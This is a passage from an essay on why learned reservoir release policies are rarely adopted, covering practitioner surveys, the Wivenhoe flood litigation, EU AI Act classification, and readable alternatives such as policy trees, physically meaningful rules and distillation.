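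Managers who are not sure what optimisation is for have little reason to pay for it. The survey also found a perception that very complex methods can cause practical problems that outweigh their benefits. *AI-Enhanced Hydropower Systems* (Varadharajan, Ajami and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, attributes low adoption of artificial intelligence in hydropower to concerns about unproven technology and a lack of clear standards or metrics for performance. It also lists concerns about access to data, data ownership and cybersecurity. These concerns are reasonable because few published comparisons test a learned policy against actual operation under fair conditions.

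In the British study, Pianosi and colleagues mention the idea that people reject optimisation because they cannot understand its workings, as a criticism that researchers sometimes make. They do not report that any respondent or consultant made it. They see it as part of a broader problem, which is that optimisation makes too little use of what practitioners know. Opacity is not among the reasons given by Helweg and colleagues in 1982 or in the 2026 white paper. The closest item on Labadie's list is the difficulty of understanding complex mathematics.

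The US Army Corps of Engineers made the clearest complaint of this kind from an organisation that runs dams, in an engineering manual published in 1997. Labadie reports that the Corps criticised methods that produce a list of ideal releases for a past series of inflows, because the basis for operating the system is "not explicitly defined" and engineers still have to interpret the results to develop a plan. Unlike such a list, a trained neural network gives a release for new conditions, but its users would still have trouble stating the basis for that release.

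Opacity could also contribute to some of the other reasons. Regulators have to understand a method before they approve it, and staff need more training for a method that is hard to follow. The respondents who wanted to manipulate and display results may have wanted to see why the software recommended them, or just to change them. If managers have never had a learned policy to consider, their failure to mention opacity is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. But practitioners have been slow to use every kind of optimisation, including kinds that produce readable rules, so opacity cannot be the whole explanation.

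### Where the claim about black boxes comes from

Researchers often state as a fact that operators reject black boxes. In *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems*, Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020) make this claim to explain why they designed more readable rules for five hydropower reservoirs in Colombia. They write in the abstract that operators "generally avoid" black-box functions for direct real-time control, and more mildly in the introduction that operators are "often reluctant" to use them. They cite Giuliani and colleagues (2014), Celeste and Billib (2009), and Teegavarapu and Simonovic (2001) to support the claim.

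Giuliani and colleagues wrote instead that operators "generally reject" the use of optimisation models to guide real-time operations, especially models that include uncertainty explicitly. Their claim is about optimisation and uncertainty, not black boxes. The policies they then developed for Conowingo Dam in the eastern United States use radial basis functions, the overlapping bump-shaped functions that Ritter and colleagues regard as a black box. They cite Celeste and Billib as evidence that operators reject optimisation, and Teegavarapu and Simonovic for the statement that operators therefore rarely use it.

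Celeste and Billib (2009), in *Evaluation of stochastic reservoir operation optimization models*, compared seven ways of computing releases for a single reservoir on an intermittent river in north-eastern Brazil. They judged the seven against a simple standard rule and a calculation with perfect forecasts. Two of the simpler approaches, a fitted surface and a hedging rule, performed better than one that combined a neural network with fuzzy logic. Their abstract doesn't mention surveying or interviewing operators.

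The seven-page paper by Teegavarapu and Simonovic concerns trade-offs between modelling and practical solutions, according to its title. It appeared a year after Teegavarapu's doctoral thesis, *Real-time operation of reservoir systems, information uncertainty, system representation and computational intractability* (Teegavarapu, 2000), which is also a modelling study and does not mention a survey in its abstract either. In the thesis, Teegavarapu developed ways to handle imprecise information and to solve problems too large for classical methods. He also designed software to support operators and hoped to bridge the gap between theory and practice.

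The claim therefore changed as researchers repeated it. It was originally about optimisation models, especially those with explicit uncertainty, but by 2020 it was about black-box functions. Neither Ritter and colleagues nor Giuliani and colleagues report how many operators considered such a policy and rejected it. The original claim most likely comes from the experience of engineers who built models and saw few people use them. They may well be right about the operators they knew, but the citations are not evidence that opacity was the reason those operators didn't use the models.

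### What operators are known to use

A report that a dam "uses AI" could refer to forecasting, advisory use or automatic control. In forecasting, a trained model might predict next week's inflow while the staff keep applying the same rule curve, so the dam has no learned release policy. In advisory use, a program recommends a release and a person decides whether to follow it. In automatic control, the program moves the gates itself.

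Forecasting has made the most visible progress. *Supporting adoption of advanced forecast informed reservoir operations tools* (Jorgensen, Giovando and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that operators of large reservoirs increasingly use advanced forecasts, which need not come from machine learning, to reduce flood risk and generate more electricity. Smaller organisations that store water for farms and towns seldom use them because they lack the necessary data and technical support. The white paper recommends trials with partners who are willing to take some risk, shared staff, and early discussions with regulators about what the law allows. These measures address a lack of capacity and legal uncertainty. A forecast is easier to adopt than a new policy because staff can compare it with the river's actual flow a few days later, and can ignore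 it if it looks wrong.

The best-documented case of advisory use is the TVA, which was not using optimisation in real time in 1982. By 2001 its schedulers were using RiverWare, a river-basin modelling program that can simulate and optimise daily operations, as Eschenbach, Magee and colleagues (2001) describe in *Goal Programming Decision Support System for Multiobjective Operation of Reservoir Systems*. The same paper notes that many others had documented that operators of multipurpose reservoirs made little day-to-day use of optimisation, so the TVA was unusual.

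RiverWare uses preemptive goal programming, in which the user ranks the goals. Suppose the user ranks avoiding flooding first, keeping a minimum flow in the river second, and generating electricity third. The program finds all the release schedules that do best on flooding, narrows them to the ones that do best on minimum flow, and then picks the one that generates the most electricity. It never accepts more flooding to generate more electricity, however large the gain.

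RiverWare solves a new problem each time from the latest data instead of using a learned policy. Nobody could check its schedule for a large river system by hand, but the TVA's schedulers used the program anyway. Evidently a calculation can be too complicated to follow and still be acceptable, at least when its users rank the goals and can change the ranking.

Labadie reported that by 2004 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many dams in the western states, was using an optimisation program called MODSIM to plan operations on the Upper Snake River in Idaho. California's Department of Water Resources had developed CALSIM to plan the joint operation of the state's water project and the Central Valley Project, which had also lacked real-time optimisation in 1982. CALSIM has an optimisation solver, and planners write its targets and priorities in a language that resembles English. Labadie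 thought that programs like these had lowered resistance because the managers who answer for the results also control the tool. This is plausible, but he did not measure it, and the faster computers and better software that arrived over the same period may also have lowered resistance.

A 2015 review by Brown and colleagues, cited by Pianosi and colleagues, concluded that optimisation was rare outside universities except in hydropower. This may be partly because the benefit is easier to see in hydropower. At the Colombian reservoirs that Ritter and colleagues studied, one company runs all five dams and aims to earn as much as possible from electricity, treating floods and river ecology at most as fixed limits. Such a company can compare two schedules by how much money they earn, while a manager who has to balance farms, towns, fish and flood safety has no common unit for comparing them.

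The exception probably does not extend to learned policies, at least in the United States. Varadharajan and colleagues describe AI adoption in the hydropower sector as low. They list reinforcement learning as a near-term opportunity, but they propose it for decision support, with operators still in charge of releases.

None of these surveys and reviews identifies a dam where a learned policy recommends daily releases or controls the gates. This is weak evidence that no such dam exists, because the surveys reached few hydropower companies, and ten water suppliers in England and Wales do not represent China's water ministry, the Korean public water company K-water, or power companies elsewhere that choose their own software. Power companies would also have a commercial reason not to publish a profitable learned policy. When Ritter and colleagues tried to find out how operators in Colombia make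 their daily decisions, they learned that companies guard this information closely because competitors could use it to predict how much electricity they will generate. The researchers had to reconstruct the likely strategies with the help of outside experts.

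## Why an opaque recommendation is hard to justify

Surveys have not shown that practitioners reject learned policies because of their opacity, but opacity could still be a good reason to reject them. An operator who releases 24 units on a program's recommendation may have to defend the decision to a manager the next morning, or to a judge eight years later. The defense the operator can give depends on which parts of the policy are hidden.

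### What can be hidden

In early February, with 55 units in the invented reservoir, 20 more expected to flow in and a demand of 10, the rule released 15 units and the trained policy released 24. Someone who asks why the policy released nine more units could be asking about the function (how the inputs become a release), the score (what the training rewarded) or the simulator (what the training assumed about the dam, the river and the weather). "Black box" usually refers only to the function.

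The operator's questions are mostly about the function, such as whether the recommendation would change if the storm brought only 5 units, or whether the recommended 24 reflects a wet February or a broken gauge. Using the rule, the operator can work out in a few seconds that 5 units of inflow would mean a release of 10. The operator can also enter 5 into the policy and get a new number, say 19. That answers the first question but doesn't help the operator judge whether 19 is prudent.

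A regulator is more likely to ask whether flood safety comes first, which depends on the score. Suppose the engineers penalized the policy 1 point for each unit of water shortage and 50 points for each unit of flooding. Suppose also that there is an even chance that releasing the extra nine units now would leave farmers short by that amount in August, and that a second storm would turn those units into flooding if they were still in the lake. Releasing them adds an average penalty of 0.5 × 9 × 1 = 4.5 points. Keeping them adds an average penalty of 9 × 50 = 450 points times the chance of the storm. The release is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 percent. With a flood penalty of 5 points per unit, the threshold would be 10 percent. If the engineers disclose the penalty of 50, a regulator can dispute it without understanding the function. If the policy came from a Pareto set, the engineers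 may never have fixed such a weight, but somebody chose one policy from the set and can say what they gave up.

Someone living downstream might ask whether the engineers accounted for the creek that joins the river below the dam. If the simulator left it out, a release that looked safe in training could add to a flood from the creek. Inspecting the policy's learned function or its score would not reveal the mistake.

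The rule curve shows a ceiling of 60 but not the reasons for choosing it. Those reasons may be lost, as they were in the Corps district whose staff could not explain their own manual. Machine-learned policies are therefore not the only ones that can have a hidden score or simulator. Engineers can fix this problem by publishing the objectives, data and assumptions, without simplifying the policy.

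### The argument from justification

The case against opaque policies is usually implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Whoever releases water must be able to defend the release with reasons.
2. An opaque policy supplies no reasons.
3. So nobody who answers for a dam can use one.

Operators mostly do have to justify flood releases, because both regulators and courts can ask them for reasons. This is less true when the lake is below its upper limit, where operators have more freedom, and in cases like Houston's, where the government had to pay even though it had good reasons for what it did.

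But "reasons" could mean reasons for a particular release or reasons to trust the policy. An operator might explain a release by saying that the ground is soaked and a second storm is coming. Or the operator might defend the policy by saying that in 1,000 simulated years the town flooded twice under the policy and five times under the rule. If a good record counts as a reason, the second premise is false, because long testing can justify a policy that nobody can explain.

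How well a policy's test record supports today's recommendation depends on how many of the tests resembled today's conditions. A thousand simulated years contain a thousand early Februaries. If one in twenty had about 55 units in the lake and 20 on the way, the test covers today's situation 50 times. Even if none of those 50 cases ended in a flood, the true risk could still be nearly 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is a lot of uncertainty for a town.

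The staff can do better by testing today's decision directly. They could start the simulator at 55 units and run the same 10,000 possible futures twice, releasing 15 units this week in one set and 24 in the other, then following the same policy in both. Suppose 300 futures end in a flood after a release of 15 and only 100 after a release of 24, but summer shortages occur in 1,000 futures after the smaller release and 1,400 after the larger one. A manager can weigh those figures and explain them to a farmer, although the function is as opaque as before. This defence depends entirely on the simulator, so the staff would need to show that it includes the creek and the gate that sticks.

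The conclusion is also too strong when the policy only advises. An operator who sees the 24, looks again at the forecast and finds a second storm behind the first has their own reason to release more water. An operator who looks and finds nothing can still release 15 and, if the town floods, say they followed the rule, but if they release 24 and August is dry, they cannot explain why they departed from it. A cautious operator will therefore tend to accept the policy's advice only when it matches their own judgement. That would lose much of the policy's advantage, since it can only improve on current practice by recommending something different.

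### How well people account for their own judgement

It would be unfair to require a full explanation of a machine-learned policy's decisions if operators cannot fully explain their own. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans*, modelled a reservoir inspired by Lake Mendocino in California, which alternates between droughts and sudden extreme rain. They simulated operators who strictly follow the formal rules, rely on past experience, adapt to forecasts, or combine these approaches. Simulated operators with a salience bias, who give priority to the return of severe events they have already seen, closely matched real operation.

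Under this bias, the simulated reservoir gradually adapted to drought, the more common extreme there, and became more vulnerable to floods despite having a rule curve. An operator with this bias could give a sensible reason for each release ("it has been dry, so we are saving water") and still leave too little room for the next storm. Using forecasts may reduce the problem.

This evidence comes from a model rather than from tests of operators. A deliberate decision to favour water supply, for example, could produce a similar storage record. A learned policy can also pick up such a bias if its training record contains several droughts and only one large flood. Engineers can check a policy for the bias by testing it on thousands of invented floods, which they cannot do with a person.

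Some evidence does favour human expertise. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the river forecasts issued by the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters combine hydrological models with their own judgement. The forecasters consistently outperformed the machine-learning models in general forecasts and flood alerts at lead times of up to 96 hours, even though the models received the observed weather and the forecasters had to rely on biased weather forecasts. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that the comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times.

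These results cover only forecasts. A river gauge shows within four days which forecast was closer, but nobody sees what would have happened after a different release. The study also compared machine learning on its own with people using conventional models, so it does not show how well a person would do with a learned model to consult.

Eos attributes the forecasters' success to their ability to recognise model errors and allow for poor data. An operator could do the same for a release policy, but it is much harder to notice that a faulty gauge produced the 24 when nobody can trace the number back to the inputs. This seems a better argument against a hidden function than the need to justify releases, because it concerns preventing a bad release and not only defending a decision.

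### The Wivenhoe litigation

The lawsuits over the 2011 Brisbane flood show what happens when a court examines operators' reasons closely. Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water up to a lake level of 67 metres and floodwater above that. At 75.7 metres, the water begins to wash away the first of three earth plugs designed to fail before the dam does. Operators then can't control the outflow through the gap. Two tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the Brisbane River between the dam and the city, so the engineers also have to time releases around flows they can't control.

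The manual listed five objectives in order of priority: keeping the dams safe, protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, finishing the flood with a full water supply, and protecting plants and animals along the river. It also set out four strategies, which *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* describes:

| Strategy | When it applied | Main concern |
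|---|---|---|
| W1 | Lake predicted to exceed 67.25 m | Keeping rural bridges open |
| W2 | Lake predicted to exceed 68.5 m, with flows downstream within set limits | Moving from protecting bridges to protecting the city |
| W3 | Lake predicted to exceed 68.5 m, with flows downstream above a limit | Protecting the city |
| W4 | Lake predicted to exceed 74 m | Protecting the dam |

The manual put the threshold for urban damage at 4,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill, a suburb of Brisbane. The flow there peaked at about 10,700 on 12 January 2011. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) attributes 39 to 51 percent of the peak to releases from Wivenhoe.

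In the trial judgment in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), Justice Beech-Jones of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the manual required engineers to use rainfall forecasts to choose a strategy. Instead, they had based the size of their releases on rain that had already fallen and planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead. They had also held releases down to keep bridges open when the manual gave priority to the city. By 11 January, the lake was so high that they had to release a great deal of water to protect the dam.

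The engineers had trouble explaining their decisions. One accepted in cross-examination that he could not remember how he had interpreted and applied the manual during the flood. The judge found two others unreliable as witnesses and did not believe they had interpreted the manual during the flood as they claimed in court. A learned policy would have an advantage here because an expert could rerun it and get exactly the release it recommended at the time, if its owner had kept the inputs and trained parameters. The court would still have to decide whether relying on that recommendation was reasonable.

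Operators can follow a written policy by hand and still face years of argument about what it means. The manual's strategies depended on the predicted level of the lake, and the courts disagreed about whether the prediction should account for planned releases. Suppose the invented reservoir has a strategy that applies when predicted storage exceeds 80 units. With 55 units in the lake, 30 expected and a planned release of 15, the prediction is 85 if the engineers ignore the release and 70 if they include it. The trial judge ignored releases, reasoning that the manual required a prediction of the maximum level. The appeal judges included them because they saw no reason to leave out the one thing the engineers controlled. The finding that the engineers should have moved to W4 depended on the trial judge's reading, and it failed on appeal.

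Seqwater, the dam's owner, won its appeal mainly because the judges applied the more lenient test for public authorities. According to Crown Law, an earlier Queensland decision had confined this test to breaches of statutory duty, but the appeal judges extended it to negligence. The judges accepted that conditions late on 7 January supported a move to W2 or W3, but not that every competent engineer would necessarily have made it.

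The appeal judges also excused a five-hour pause in opening the gates on 10 January, which the trial judge had thought unreasonable. The pause was a response to a telephone call from a Brisbane City Council manager, who warned that damage would begin at 3,500 cubic metres per second, not 4,000. A trained policy has no input for a telephone call, so a person would have had to decide whether to override the policy.

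Both courts relied on simulations to judge what the engineers should have done. Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer called by the flood victims, presented ten alternative ways to operate the dams. The defendants' lawyers cross-examined him for 22 days, partly over whether he had used hindsight, and more than 370 pages of the trial judgment deal with his evidence. The trial judge accepted three of the ten. According to *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, even the best sequence of releases would have left a peak of about 8,300 cubic metres per second at Moggill. The appeal judges concluded that if there had been negligence, only owners whose properties flooded because the flow exceeded that level could have recovered their losses. So a court can accept simulations as evidence about a release, but the owner of a learned policy should expect opposing lawyers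 to examine the simulator just as closely.

The manual also gave dam owners legal protection. As the Supreme Court of New South Wales explained, Queensland law exempted an owner from liability for acts done honestly, without negligence and in line with the manual's procedures, and transferred the liability to the state. An owner who used a learned policy in place of the manual would have lost that exemption. It would also have been hard for engineers to argue that they had followed widely accepted professional practice. The trial judge found that accepted practice at other dams always depended on complying with the local manual, so engineers who had not complied with theirs could not rely on that defence. Both obstacles apply to any new policy that the manual doesn't include, whether it is opaque or readable.

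The case was costly for the operators despite the eventual win on appeal. SunWater, which managed flood operations for Seqwater, and the State of Queensland settled before the appeal hearing. GreenCareer reports that SunWater settled for 440 million Australian dollars. Seqwater initially disputed that it owed a duty of care, but dropped this argument shortly before the appeal hearing, according to Maurice Blackburn, the flood victims' law firm.

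### The European Union's AI Act

Regulators can also demand an explanation before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components used to manage and operate water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but many dam release policies would probably fall outside this category.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must be intended as a safety component, serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that a member state has designated as critical.

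The second condition excludes many reservoirs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines water supply as drinking water and waste water. A dam that only controls floods or supplies farms would not count, even with a city below it. A hydropower dam could count under electricity, because the guidelines include generation.

The condition about safety components is harder to apply. Under the draft, a safety component prevents or limits physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald reads this as excluding systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost, so a policy trained to generate more electricity would be excluded. A program that opens the gates to stop water flowing over a dam fits the definition much better, although under the draft it also matters whether a backup system could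 prevent the damage.

A release that floods a town but leaves the dam intact is a difficult case. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as protecting either the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. That is broader than the draft guidelines and could cover the town. But under the recital, the infrastructure must also be able to function without the component. A policy that sets every release might fail that test, while a separate program that intervenes only in floods would pass.

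Using a system only for advice would not automatically keep it out of the high-risk category. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies some advisory systems as high-risk and others as not. A program that warns an electricity control room of likely outages is not high-risk, because it only gives the staff more options. A program that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. None of the examples involves reservoir releases. The closest is a system that links water levels to the management of locks for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding, which the Commission counts as high-risk.

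Even the final guidelines would not settle the matter, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe them as non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

A high-risk system can still be used, but its provider has to manage its risks, check data quality, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, give users information about the system, arrange for human oversight, and make sure the system is accurate, robust and secure. For a release policy, the documentation could reveal much of what the score and the simulator contain, and the logs would help an investigator reconstruct a release. Oversight would be harder with a hidden function, because the person in charge has to be able to recognise a bad recommendation.

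These duties do not apply yet, so they cannot explain why uptake has been slow so far. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers who want to prepare have little detailed guidance. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to show how to comply, and it concerned quality management.

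## Policies that operators can read

Engineers can avoid a hidden function by choosing a readable form for the policy before they train it, such as a short series of tests or a handful of target levels for the lake. The computer then searches only among policies of that form. The resulting policy may perform less well, since the best policy for a reservoir may be too complicated to write on a page. Choosing a readable form also doesn't reveal a hidden score or a hidden simulator.

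### Policy trees

A policy tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction. This one has two tests and would suit the invented reservoir:

- Does the lake hold more than 50 units?
  - No: release 80 percent of demand.
  - Yes: is the expected inflow above 15 units?
    - No: release the full demand.
    - Yes: lower the lake to 50 units.

In early February, with 55 units in the lake and 20 expected, both answers are yes, so the operator releases 55 + 20 − 50 = 25 units. The four-bump policy gave nearly the same release, 24, but here the operator can explain that the lake was above 50 and the forecast was above 15. With an expected inflow of only 5, the release would have been 10.

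The tree's faults are just as easy to find. It has no test for the date, so it would also lower the lake to 50 in May, when farmers want it to fill. It releases 10 when the expected inflow is 15 but 21 when the expected inflow is 16, so a small change in the forecast more than doubles the release. An irrigation manager could object to the first fault and a regulator to the second before the policy was used.

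Herman and Giuliani (2018), in *Policy tree optimization for threshold-based water resources management over multiple timescales*, developed a way for a computer to find good trees. They used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary search that changes the structure of a rule as well as its numbers. Herman's *Policy Tree Optimization*, the open-source code for the method, includes an example for Folsom Reservoir. Each test compares the storage, the day of the year or the inflow with a threshold. Each branch ends in one of seven actions: meet the full demand, meet 90, 80, 70, 60 or 50 percent of it, or release water for flood control. The search works like this:

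1. The computer creates 100 random trees.
2. It uses each tree to run a simulated Folsom day by day from October 1995 to September 2016, and gives the tree a penalty score.
3. It keeps the 20 trees with the lowest penalties as parents.
4. It makes new trees, usually by crossover, which replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. It also mutates trees, for example by shifting a threshold.
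5. It scores the new trees and repeats the process.

In the two-test tree, a mutation might change the 50 to 46. Crossover might replace "release 80 percent of demand" with a branch from another tree that tests whether June has begun. If the new tree causes fewer shortages without more flooding, it gets a lower penalty and is likely to become a parent.

The example limits trees to a depth of seven, but a tree with seven tests on every path still has 128 endings. An engineer who wants a readable policy has to set a lower limit or prune the tree afterwards.

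At Folsom, Herman and Giuliani searched for the best thresholds for triggering flood control and water conservation. They scored policy trees on many climate scenarios and let the trees include indicators of long-term climate change, so one tree could contain both today's rule and the conditions for changing it. An earlier conference abstract, *Policy tree optimization for adaptive management of water resources systems* (Giuliani, 2017), reports that trees outperformed dynamic programming policies at Folsom and adapted well to a wide range of climates. It gives no figures, and dynamic programming is an older method with well-known limits, so the result does not show how trees would compare with a neural network.

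Even short trees can overfit. Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search*, note that policy search tends to fit the particular sequence of floods and droughts in its training data. They tested remedies on trees for Folsom, using artificial daily flows based on a reconstruction of the distant past. Choosing among trees by their results on separate data helped, and so did some ways of combining several trees. But combined trees are harder to read, because an operator checking the average of ten trees has to follow all ten.

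Nayak, Herman and Steinschneider (2018), in *Balancing Flood Risk and Water Supply in California*, extended the method to short-term forecasts and groundwater storage. They argue that policies based on forecasts should be unambiguous rules that engineers can test on years outside the training data. The Wivenhoe courts disagreed over whether a predicted lake level included planned releases, which shows why unambiguous rules are valuable. A tree that has run in a simulator has no such ambiguity, because the program needs an exact definition of every input.

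Readable thresholds can also determine when to replace a policy. Politecnico di Milano's *New publication on adaptive reservoir management under climate change* (2026) describes a framework in which thresholds for demand, flood risk and the state of the river trigger a new round of optimisation. Users of a manual with such a trigger could tell when the manual was out of date, even if its policy was opaque.

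### Rules with physical meaning

The five Colombian reservoirs supply four power plants, on tributaries of the Nechí River, that generate about 15 percent of the country's electricity. Ritter and colleagues gave every adjustable number in their rules for these reservoirs a physical meaning, instead of limiting the number of tests. They needed six rules with 12 numbers, whereas earlier studies had used 117 numbers for three reservoirs and 134 or 176 for four.

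Each day the rules first set a target for the whole system, as a share of full power. In one of the optimised policies, which the researchers call S, the formula is:

target = 0.637 × storage + 0.033 × price + 0.168 × inflow + 0.161 × climate

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. Storage measures how full the reservoirs are, giving more weight to water upstream because it will pass through more turbines. Price and inflow are the typical values for the time of year. Climate tracks El Niño, which brings Colombia less rain, and La Niña, which brings more. If the inputs are 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the target is about 0.63, or roughly 1,180 of the system's 1,883 megawatts.

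The other rules divide this target among the plants and make exceptions. One exception creates space for floods. If inflow to the system has averaged more than 135 cubic metres per second over eight days and the Porce II reservoir is more than 60 percent full, its turbines run at full power. For Porce III, the last reservoir in the chain, the threshold is 86 percent. The difference surprised the researchers, who concluded that it is best to hold back floods from the southern branch of the system before the two branches meet. Operators could use their knowledge of the river to dispute that conclusion, but it would be little help in judging where a bump should be centred.

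Meaningful numbers also make mistakes easier to notice. Ritter and colleagues list the number that sets the minimum flow below Porce III as 0.618 but discuss it as 0.637. A reader can see straight away that the minimum is either 62 or 64 percent of the lowest natural flow on record for the month.

The researchers scored the policies on four objectives. Average energy is the mean power output, and firm energy is the monthly output that the system exceeds in 95 percent of months. Flood hazard measures yearly peak flows above what Porce III's turbines can pass. Flow alteration measures how far the river's flow below the dams departs from its natural pattern. The search ran the model more than 300,000 times on data for 2002 to 2011, took 175 hours and produced 2,500 policies. The researchers then tested these on data for 2012 to 2015, and 45 of them, including Policy S, beat recorded operation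 on all four objectives.

| Objective | Better if | Recorded operation | Policy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm energy (MW) | higher | 729 | 796 |
| Average energy (MW) | higher | 1,017 | 1,086 |
| Flood hazard (m³/s · year) | lower | 280 | 232 |
| Flow alteration (m³/s) | lower | 27.6 | 11.4 |

Testing on separate years makes this stronger evidence than many of the results for opaque policies. Still, the researchers chose the successful policies by their results in the test years, so some of the 45 may have been lucky. The simulated policies were also given the exact inflow for the next day, which reduced spills and accounts for part of the extra energy. The real operators were pursuing revenue, not these four objectives, so their worse results on flow alteration are unsurprising.

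Ritter and colleagues lacked the computing power to run a black-box policy alongside their own, so they did not compare the two. They accept that traditional rules may perform worse than more flexible functions, and say the comparison would be important. Their results therefore show that readable rules can look better in a simulator than recorded operation, but not how much performance was lost by keeping the rules readable.

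### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation starts with an opaque policy and tries to replace it with a readable one. Engineers run the trained network through the simulator and record what it does in thousands of situations. They then fit a tree that predicts the network's release from the same inputs. If the tree does well enough, it operates the reservoir and the network is no longer needed. (Engineers can also keep the network in charge and use the tree only as an explanation of it.)

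The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the share of situations in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

fidelity = number of situations with the same action ÷ number of situations tested

This suits a policy that picks from a short list of releases. If releases can take any value, exact matches are rare, so engineers have to decide how close a match must be to count.

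A tree with high fidelity can still fail seriously. Suppose a tree for the invented reservoir matches the network in 50 of the year's 52 weeks. Its fidelity is 96 percent, but if the other two weeks are the ones with storms, it has failed to copy the network's flood protection. Engineers therefore also need to measure how much performance the tree loses. They can run both policies through the same simulated years and compare their scores, or calculate the value lost in each disagreement. In the Huanren example, the modest turbine output had a total value of 11.3 and the highest output 11.1, so a tree that chose the highest output would lose 0.2.

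In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fit a simple policy to imitate the network, giving extra weight to situations where a different action would lose a lot of reward. They tested the method on standard control problems and on financial trading, where most of the profit comes from a few sharp price movements. Floods similarly concentrate large losses in short periods, so the method may suit reservoirs.

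They also derive a lower limit on how well the copy can perform. The limit subtracts a penalty that grows with the largest difference between the two policies, multiplied by γ / (2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, that multiplier is 495,000, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. The limit is useful for guiding training, but it can't be used to certify a copy that clearly differs from the network in even one situation, so somebody still has to run the simulation to check how such a copy performs.

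In simulation, a distilled policy can outperform the network it was trained to imitate. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that switches connections in a small simulated electricity grid. Their tree had 100 endings and agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test situations. Each policy then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks. The tree completed 59 and the network 37. The researchers suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always chose the same action in the same situation. In one episode, however, the tree briefly pushed a power line more than 20 percent over its limit. The tree also relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, so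 the tree would have been a misleading guide to how the network chose its actions.

That tree was up to 18 tests deep, which is a lot to follow by hand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that removes parts of a distilled tree step by step and measures the reward after each cut. A manager could use these measurements to decide how much to cut, seeing, for example, that going from 40 endings to 8 would reduce electricity generation by 2 percent.

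An engineer can train a readable policy directly, without first training a network. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for decision trees with a policy-gradient method, starting from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) compared short formulas evolved directly in a simulator with formulas fitted to a network's decisions. On benchmark control problems, the directly evolved formulas did better on average. This makes sense because a short formula has little capacity, and distillation uses some of it to copy patterns in the network's decisions, including ones that serve no purpose.

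### Fewer inputs

A policy is also easier to check if it has fewer inputs. A four-bump policy with six inputs contains 52 numbers, and one with two inputs contains 20. More importantly, a policy with only two inputs fits on one chart. Engineers can put the date along the bottom and storage up the side, then colour each point by the release, even if a neural network calculated it. Operators still would not know why the network calculates a large release in early February, but they could see every situation in which it does. A third input would require a separate chart for each of its values.

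Most real reservoir policies are already simple, using only storage and the season, and occasionally a forecast of river flow, according to *Toward Joint Information Selection and Policy Learning in Water Resources Management* (Zaniolo, Giuliani and Herman, 2026). The review treats this as a weakness because monitoring networks and forecasts now provide far more information. Researchers who study input selection are mostly trying to find the few extra inputs worth having. *Making the most of data* (Giuliani, Pianosi and Castelletti, 2015) sets out a method for choosing the most valuable information and estimating its value to operations.

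Engineers can choose a policy's inputs before training, after training, or in the same search that trains the policy, as Zanutto and colleagues did with forecasts at Lake Como. In *A Feature Selection Framework for Enhancing Interpretability and Performance*, Yang, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) combined direct policy search with recursive feature elimination on a chain of reservoirs in the Nile basin. Recursive feature elimination ranks the inputs by importance, removes the weakest, and repeats with the rest. Inputs that help reservoirs work together, such as the water level at a neighbouring dam, consistently ranked high. Reservoirs run for hydropower needed different inputs from those run for irrigation, and some useful inputs were outside the conventional set.

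The researchers expect this to make policies more interpretable. Operators can see which gauges matter and which to check when a recommendation looks odd. But an operator used to working from storage and season may find a policy harder to accept if it also depends on a lake that someone else manages.

### What readability costs

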